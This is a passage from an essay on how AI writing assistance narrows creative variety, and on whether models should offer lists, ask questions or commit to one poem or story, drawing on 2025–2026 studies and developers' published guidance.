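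A larger experiment separated ideas from wording. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group worked alone. A second group saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing each of their own and could use, change or ignore them. The third group wrote their own metaphors and received AI suggestions only for the accompanying explanations. The table gives the average similarity between a metaphor and the rest of its pool, so lower numbers mean more variety.

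| Writers | No AI | AI metaphors offered | AI explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

An optional list of five made both pools narrower. Help with explanations left the metaphors about as varied as before, but Dong and Yakura found that the combined responses, metaphor plus explanation, also became more alike. Without AI, non-native speakers' responses were more varied than native speakers'. That difference was no longer detectable when the AI supplied metaphors, but the direct test of whether it had shrunk was inconclusive.

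The list still helped individual writers, raising ratings for how apt and well explained their metaphors were by three to four points out of 100. For novelty and surprise, only native speakers gained on average, and the weakest metaphors improved most.

Dong and Yakura also tested a form of steering. They gave three models descriptions of the real participants, including age, education and first language, and asked the models to write as those people. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human one. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of the people who worked alone. Steering by background did not reproduce the public's mix, though more personal information might give better results.

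de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effects from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a random piece made with AI would be more typical of its group than a random piece made without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. One person would hardly notice this, but it could matter across millions of users. The effect was strongest when people had to find ideas for a specific problem.

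Using a different chatbot may not fill the gaps either. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wenger and Kenett gave 22 models and 102 people the same verbal creativity tests. The models' answers resembled one another more than the people's did, although individual models scored at least as well as the average person.

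### Where a person enters the process

In these studies, people wrote the final text themselves. When a model does most of the writing, the mix of work that reaches the public depends on which part people still do. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a separate run of GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage. The study produced 427 story versions, and 227 other people rated their creativity from 1 to 7.

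Stories from all-human chains had a diversity of 0.53, measured as one minus their average similarity to other stories on the same prompt. Stories from all-AI chains had a diversity of 0.19, but raters found them more creative (5.10 versus 4.35). Li and colleagues then gave people one role in chains that were otherwise all AI.

| What people did | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|
| Planned the story | 0.358 |
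| Wrote the draft | 0.278 |
| Reviewed the drafts | 0.214 |
| Revised the drafts | 0.401 |

Reviewers had little influence because the model often ignored their advice. People who wrote drafts had to follow an AI plan, and the model then rewrote their work twice, removing much of the variety they had added. Human revisers added the most variety, since no AI stage directly followed their final revision. Their stories had the lowest average creativity of the four groups (4.54), but the differences between roles were not statistically significant, with about 24 chains per group. Li and colleagues favour human planning because it increased diversity without an apparent loss of creativity.

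A plan is a detailed form of steering, while reviewing is closer to asking for another version with a few comments. The results therefore suggest that steering preserves more of the variety available to the public when people supply a story's content than when they react to a story. The model was old by 2026, and its temperature of 0.5 probably made the AI chains more repetitive, so the gaps may differ in size for current assistants.

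Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, found a similar order in 1,000-word stories by 285 students. Each student wrote one story alone and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next day. Similarity averaged 0.779 among students who could only accept or reject the model's work, 0.743 among those who collaborated throughout, and 0.710 among those who supplied the idea and outline. The stories written alone averaged 0.647, but everyone wrote them first, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the difference between them and the AI-assisted stories. Comparisons among the three AI groups are safer because students were randomly assigned to them.

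Students who could only accept or reject were much like the reader who regenerates. In the invented case, that reader always ends up with the right version, so the public's mix stays at 60/30/10. But these students' stories were the most alike. One likely reason is that few people have an exact story in mind, and many accept the first one that seems good enough.

### Editing

All the results so far concern complete works, from single metaphors to 1,000-word stories. Editing differs because the writer has already chosen what to say. If a model polishes everyone's poems, the mix of A, B and C can stay at 60/30/10 while the wording of all three becomes more alike.

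In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured how polishing by language models affects variation in writing complexity, as part of an analysis of more than 880,000 texts. They had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. The statistically significant reductions in variance ranged from 21% to 50% across datasets and models. The result varied with the model and the instruction. Llama 3 halved the variance of the Reddit stories when it rephrased them, but when it corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose slightly, possibly by chance.

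The edited texts mostly kept their subject matter, with 87% of similarity scores between originals and edits above 0.95. A high score doesn't guarantee that an edit kept the meaning, because changing a few words can reverse a claim. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models consistently altered what writers intended.

Sourati and colleagues also looked at complete texts posted over time, including 318,490 Reddit stories. The variance in their complexity began to decline gradually after ChatGPT's release. Increases in the share of stories that a detector classified as AI-written also helped predict later declines, but the test used delays of up to 20 months with only 83 months of data, so the result is easy to overinterpret. The editing experiment gives much better evidence of cause, though only for style.

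### Tastes that change

The calculations also assume that people always want the same version. If a model always writes A, and with each poem one in ten of the remaining B and C readers comes to prefer A, the share who want A rises from 60% to 86% after ten poems. Satisfaction rises by the same amount, so a developer who measured only satisfaction would see steady improvement while demand for B and C shrank.

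This isn't necessarily bad for the people whose tastes change, since learning to enjoy a new kind of poem can be a pleasure. But the model has influenced the preferences the developer uses to judge it. If readers instead receive poems at the population's frequencies, and one in ten adopts the version they just read, the expected shares remain 60/30/10. Accurate steering also preserves the shares, but only because nobody sees a version they don't already like.

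There is preliminary evidence that using AI affects what people later create. Dolan reports that in a small subset of the studies de Rooij and Biskjaer reviewed, people's ideas remained more alike on new tasks after they stopped using the AI. These studies measured what people produced, which may not reflect what they like to read.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model how repeated use could change writing style. In the simplest version, a writer with preferred style r who uses a shared model with style q eventually settles at

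(1 − λ)r + λq,

where λ is the pressure to conform. Suppose two writers prefer short sentences 20% and 80% of the time, the model uses them 50% of the time, and λ is 0.5. The writers end up at 35% and 65%, which halves the gap between them. If retraining on users' writing moves the model's own share to 60%, the writers end up at 40% and 70%. The common style has shifted, but the gap is still 30 points. Personalized models can preserve more of the difference, because each one learns partly from its own user.

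The analysis is theoretical and covers style, not ideas. It also explains why writers might conform more than is good for everyone. A writer who adopts the common style becomes easier to read but bears only part of the loss of distinctiveness, because other people valued the difference too. In the invented case, a poet who switches from C to A may gain readers, but the 10% who want C then have one fewer poet writing for them.

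## Which target suits poems, stories and brainstorms

In the 60/30/10 example, every request was a choice among three poems, but real requests vary much more. A podcast name takes a few seconds to judge, while a short story takes several minutes. Users may want one result or a page of them. A prompt may reveal a good deal about the user's taste or almost nothing. People can often combine two ideas, but seldom two finished poems.

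The time needed to judge an item largely determines how long a list should be. Suppose a user would rate each response somewhere between 0 and 10, with every rating equally likely and independent of the others. If the user reads k responses and keeps the best, its expected rating is

10k/(k + 1),

which comes to 5 for one response, 6.7 for two, 8.3 for five and 9.1 for ten. Adding one more response to a list of k raises this by

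10/((k + 1)(k + 2)).

The list should grow until that gain is smaller than the effort of reading another item, measured in the same points. If reading a name takes 0.1 points of effort, the best list has nine names. If reading a poem takes 1 point, the best list has two poems, and if reading a story takes 3 points, it has one story. These effort figures are invented, and ratings that clustered around the middle would make every list shorter, but names would still justify a longer list than stories. The responses also have to be really different. Ten names that are small variations on two ideas are worth about 6.7 points, not 9.1.

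| Request | Time to judge one | Results needed | Taste in the prompt | Do parts combine? | Good first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names or slogans | Seconds | One, picked from many | Little | Rarely | A spread |
| Ideas for an event | Seconds | Several | Practical limits | Often | A spread |
| Poem on a subject | Under a minute | One | Little | Rarely | One poem, or a few very short ones |
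| Poem for an occasion | Under a minute | One | The occasion, but seldom the tone | Rarely | A question, then one poem |
| Short story | Several minutes | One | Part of the plot | Premises do, drafts don't | A few premises, then one draft |

### Brainstorms

Overton pluralism needs the least adjustment for brainstorms. Someone who asks for ideas wants several, expects to discard most of them, and loses only a few seconds on a bad one. They can also combine ideas, and a list of nine contains 36 possible pairs. Most pairs are useless, but one or two may be better than any single idea on the list.

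Judging whether two ideas differ is also easier than judging whether two poems do. In the user study by Jain and colleagues, annotators who marked pairs of responses as same or different agreed 92% of the time on open-ended design and problem-solving tasks, such as planning a room that is comfortable and uses little energy. On creative writing they agreed 74% of the time. Each figure comes from only 15 pairs, but the gap makes sense, because two ways of heating a room differ physically, while two sonnets may differ only in tone.

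The main worry about lists is fixation, where seeing an example makes it harder to think of anything unlike it. Dong and Yakura's experiment partly supports this, since people's metaphors became more alike when they saw AI metaphors first, but hardly changed when the AI helped only with explanations. However, a person might have borrowed a metaphor because it was good and still have been able to think of others. Researchers could test this by asking each person for more ideas after the list and counting how many new kinds they produced.

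A longer list doesn't seem to solve the problem, judging by Doshi and Hauser's comparison of one idea with five. Most of their writers stopped before the fifth idea, so a model should probably put its most different ideas near the top. A user who fears fixation can write down a few ideas first, then ask the model for kinds of ideas that are missing.

Take the request "Give me ideas for a fundraiser for our village library." The model needn't ask anything first, because a wrong guess wastes one line. It can assume that volunteers will run the event on a small budget. It should then vary what matters to an organiser, such as where the money comes from and who would turn up, and give nine ideas in a line each:

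- a second-hand book sale
- a sponsored reading marathon for children
- a quiz night
- a supper where every dish comes from a novel
- an auction of local skills, such as an hour of hedge-trimming
- name plates on shelves for people who pay for new books
- a ghost walk
- an open-gardens day
- a paid vote on which councillor must read a romance novel aloud

The model could ask below the list how many volunteers there are. If the user says four, the supper is probably impractical, but the auction could take place during the quiz's interval. The model's second response no longer needs to cover the Overton window, because the user has started to steer.

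### Poems

Most people who ask for a poem want one poem. Whether the model should write it straight away depends mainly on whether the poem is for someone in particular.

A model asked to "write a poem about the sea" doesn't need to ask what mood the user wants. The user may have no preference, and part of the pleasure is not knowing what will come. One poem that commits to a single approach is a good response, and a user who dislikes it can ask for another. Very short forms are an exception, because the user can read several quickly. Three traditional haiku have 51 syllables in total and a sonnet has 140, so all three haiku take less than half the time to read. Offering several longer poems also changes how people read them, since someone comparing three sonnets is looking for reasons to reject two.

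When users request a poem for an occasion, they usually leave out facts as well as the tone they want. Even a wide range of retirement poems won't mention that somebody's father drove the number 12 bus for 31 years if the user hasn't said so. Offering a range can help users discover what they like, but the model has to ask for the facts it doesn't know.

For "Write a poem for my dad's retirement party", the model should ask what he did for work, whether there's a story everyone tells about him, and whether the poem should be funny. It should also say what it will write if the user would rather not answer, perhaps sixteen warm, slightly funny lines that take under a minute to read aloud. Suppose the user replies that he drove a bus, that he once drove his whole route with a goat on board, and that the poem should be funny. The model then writes one poem, with the goat near the end, because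 choosing between several would only take the user more time.

A shorter exchange would be enough for a card that the user has to sign in five minutes. The model can write four usable lines right away and leave an obvious place for a name or a detail.

### Stories

At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word story takes eight minutes to read, and five take forty. Five 40-word premises take less than a minute. A user who picks a premise and then reads one full draft sees five directions in under nine minutes, and can also combine premises before the model writes the draft.

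What a premise conceals is the voice. Zhang and colleagues give a formula that makes this loss explicit. If X is the prompt, Z the outline and Y the finished text, then

H(Y | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + H(Y | X, Z).

The left side is the total variety of the texts. The first term on the right is the variety that comes from the outlines, and the second is the variety that remains when the outline stays the same. Suppose a model can write eight equally likely kinds of story, combining four premises with two voices. The total is 3 bits, of which the premises account for 2 and the voices for 1. A list of premises shows the user everything about the plot but nothing about the voice, so it is less useful to readers who care more about the voice. Adding the first two sentences of each story would reveal much of the voice with little extra text.

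Li and colleagues found benefits from human planning, which is indirect evidence for involving people at this stage, but their participants wrote their own plans. Users who only pick from a model's plans contribute much less, so the list should come with an invitation to change or replace a premise.

Full drafts are worth comparing when they are very short, or when a writer has settled the plot and wants to hear it in two voices. But a parent who asks for a story when the child is already in bed wants one story, not a list of premises to choose from.

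For "Write a short story about two sisters who inherit a house", the model could offer four premises:

- One sister wants to sell. The other has secretly been living there for a year. The estate agent narrates, as comedy.
- The house is in a country neither has visited, and the neighbours greet them by name.
- They agree about everything at once, and the story gradually shows why they are so polite to each other.
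- The will gives the house to whichever sister can prove that their mother was happy there.

These premises differ in genre, narrator and, most importantly, in what the sisters want, which will shape the plot more than the house's décor will. If the user answers, "The third, but let the estate agent tell it," the model should write one draft that follows both instructions. If the user says "just write it", the model should pick a premise and write the story without apologising for leaving out the other three.

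### Writing tools that show alternatives

Chat windows show text in a single column, which makes options awkward to compare. Several research tools use other layouts. Luminate (2024) generates dimensions of style and content for a writer to explore, and Zhang and colleagues note that it needs a person to steer it. *Do Conversational Interfaces Limit Creativity?* (2025) presents a visual graph for planning and open-ended exploration, where writers can save and share chains of prompts as templates. *PromptCanvas* (2025) builds its workspace from widgets that writers can combine. According to *TombWriter* (2026), ABScribe helps writers explore several variations of a text, and TaleBrush lets them control a story by sketching. ABScribe is closer to Overton pluralism and TaleBrush to steerable pluralism.

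According to *TombWriter*, 15 theatre professionals who used Dramatron, a system for writing scripts with a language model, valued it for inspiration but felt little ownership of the results. They treated its scripts as "provocations" rather than finished work. In a seven-month study by Grigis and De Angeli, professional playwrights used AI throughout and still regarded the creative effort as their own, but most eventually rejected AI as unsuitable for writing plays.

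A professional may use a system's output as a brainstorm even when it looks like a finished script. That favours a range of fragments over one long draft, at least for people who intend to write the final text themselves. It is little evidence of what suits someone who wants a verse for a card, and neither finding comes from comparing a tool that shows alternatives with one that doesn't.

Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, argue for showing several personas side by side, each with its own perspective or expertise. They reason that a single polished answer spares users the work of comparing perspectives and noticing gaps, and that this work is good for them. It may well be good for a student learning to write, who has to decide why one opening is better than another, but it only delays a busy person with a card to sign. Personas are also hard to sustain.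 Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which models drifted noticeably from their assigned persona within about eight turns, so three distinct voices might sound much the same by the middle of a long writing session.

Their paper is a review and proposal, not an experiment, and they point out that researchers mostly evaluate pluralistic AI with automatic metrics or expert annotation rather than with its actual users. A fairly simple trial would help for creative requests. Researchers could randomly assign people who really need a poem to get one poem, three poems, or a question followed by one poem, then record how long they spent, whether they used the result, and whether they still liked it a week later.

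### What developers ask of their models

Published guidance from AI developers already treats creative requests differently. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic wants its Claude models to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want changes to its content.

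OpenAI (2025) gives more specific examples in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The terms in the last column below come from pluralistic alignment, not from OpenAI.

| Request | Recommended response | Closest target |
|---|---|---|
| A witty name for a podcast about Las Vegas property | Three names, then a question about whether any of them appeals | Overton |
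| A tweet announcing a bakery sale | Three versions, each labelled with the emphasis it suits, then a question about the brand | Overton, leading to steering |
| A Valentine's card for a husband | Questions about tone, memories and his qualities | Steerable |
| An unrhymed forest poem with exactly 9 or 13 syllables in each line | One draft, with advice to check the syllables | None: one committed answer |

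None of the four involves matching a population. In the next turn of the tweet example, the user asks for a line about free shipping without choosing a version. The recommended reply picks one of the three versions and adds the line, so the user gets several versions only while they are useful.

OpenAI generally wants the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Usually the model should "take a stab" at the task and say what further information would help. It should replace a trivial question with a stated assumption that the user can correct. For the Valentine's card, OpenAI prefers questions, even though a bad draft does no lasting harm, because a completely generic card wouldn't move the conversation forward. This fits the distinction between missing facts and missing taste. Still, a short draft with the questions underneath would serve both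 the user who wants to talk about their husband and the one who doesn't, and OpenAI also recommends asking and making a start at the same time where feasible.

When a program rather than a person will receive the output, the model should return exactly what the instructions ask for, without questions, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. An app that prints a generated verse straight onto a card can't use a menu of options or a follow-up question, so the developer has to collect the customer's preferences beforehand or accept a default.

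On topics with several perspectives, OpenAI asks its model to describe the significant views fairly, giving each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. For creative work and role-play, it tells the model not to impose an objective point of view, so a villain's speech doesn't need a paragraph for the other side. OpenAI also asks for creativity "where appropriate", including some risk-taking, and rejects "vegas living" as a podcast name because the idea is too common.

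OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The listed changes don't mention creative requests, but both updates also included small edits that the notes don't describe. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in one ChatGPT model, such as sentences that begin "If you want…". Many offers of another version begin that way, so inviting users to steer can conflict with not pestering them. OpenAI says the Model Spec partly describes its models and partly sets a target for them, so these examples are better evidence of what it wants than of what users receive.

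### The case for one committed answer

One view is that developers should forget about pluralism for creative work and make the default answer as good as possible. Someone who commissions a poem expects one poem. The poet may write six drafts, but hands over only the one that works. Choosing is a large part of the craft, and a model that returns all six drafts, as under Overton pluralism, leaves the choice to a user who may be worse at it. Asking about tone, as a steerable model might, has a similar drawback, because it makes users direct a work that they hoped would surprise them. Distributional pluralism selects answers by how common they are in a population instead of judging how good they are.

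There are good reasons for a model to always write the most popular option. Doing so satisfies more one-time readers than varying the output in proportion to the public's preferences. Many users can't describe their taste, and some will take the first item on any list. Offering a menu can also be a way of avoiding a decision. Askell and colleagues want Claude's help to be substantive, not "watered-down" or "hedge-everything". They are discussing helpfulness in general, but five lukewarm poems would be a fair example of what they want to avoid.

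But a good poet asks who is retiring before writing a retirement poem. Asking for the facts is part of exercising judgment, as long as the questions are few and the user can easily answer them. The argument also doesn't apply to brainstorms, where the user has asked for many ideas and intends to choose among them.

The quality of today's defaults is another problem. In Hamilton and Mimno's sample, half of the stories by small 2026 models contained a lighthouse, and an editor would object to such repetition in a novelist's work. It looks much more like a by-product of training than a deliberate choice, so a defender of the single good default has to explain how developers would produce one.

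Different poets would make different judgments about the same commission, but an assistant may make the same judgment for everyone who types the same request. Ghosh and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so even an excellent default would become tiresome on that scale. The argument for commitment is therefore right that the answer should usually be one finished poem or story, but it gives no reason for everyone to receive the same one.

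### Combining the targets

Wu and Bodhwani observe that one system can pursue several kinds of pluralism, but needs separate evidence for each. Three combinations are particularly useful for creative work.

The simplest is to steer first and then spread out within the stated taste. If a is the attribute that the user has specified, the model works within a smaller window,

W(x, a) = {y ∈ W(x) : y faithfully reflects a},

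and tries to cover that. Suppose someone asks for four bleak poems about the sea and receives two about drowned sailors, one about a seaside resort in February and a cheerful one about dolphins. A test of variety alone would count three kinds of poem, and a test of steering alone would count three bleak ones. The user has received only two different bleak poems. An evaluator therefore has to apply both tests to the same items, or a model could look varied by ignoring the request.

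The second combination is a spread for a particular group, such as jokes for a wedding speech that must amuse both families. It corresponds to the separate reference sets that Wu and Bodhwani describe for opinions. Surveys often include too few people from a particular group to show the range of tastes within it. In a survey of 1,000 adults, perhaps 200 are over 65, and if one in ten of those reads poetry regularly, only 20 people remain, too few to divide further by taste. A language model could invent more such readers, but Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating an invented persona as equivalent to a measured population. For a wedding speech, it would be easier to ask the couple what each family finds funny.

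Distributional pluralism gives each user one answer but varies it between users, which meets the objection about defaults most directly. The model drafts a set of acceptable premises, a separate program picks one at random, and the model writes that story as well as it can. The program makes the draw because models are bad at producing choices with the right frequencies, as Meister and colleagues found with coin tosses. With 20 equally likely premises, a class of 30 pupils who all typed the same prompt would receive about 16 different premises between them, on average.

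If the model has good reason to think that this user would prefer one of the premises, it should write that one, since a random choice could pick one the user likes less. Random choice is for premises that the model can't rank for that user, which will be most of them when the prompt is six words long and the user is new. For a returning user, the program can also remove premises it has already used.

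A random draw can't produce a premise that is missing from the set. The developer could add premises from other models and from people, or have the model write a new set for each request, although the premises it writes most often would probably recur.
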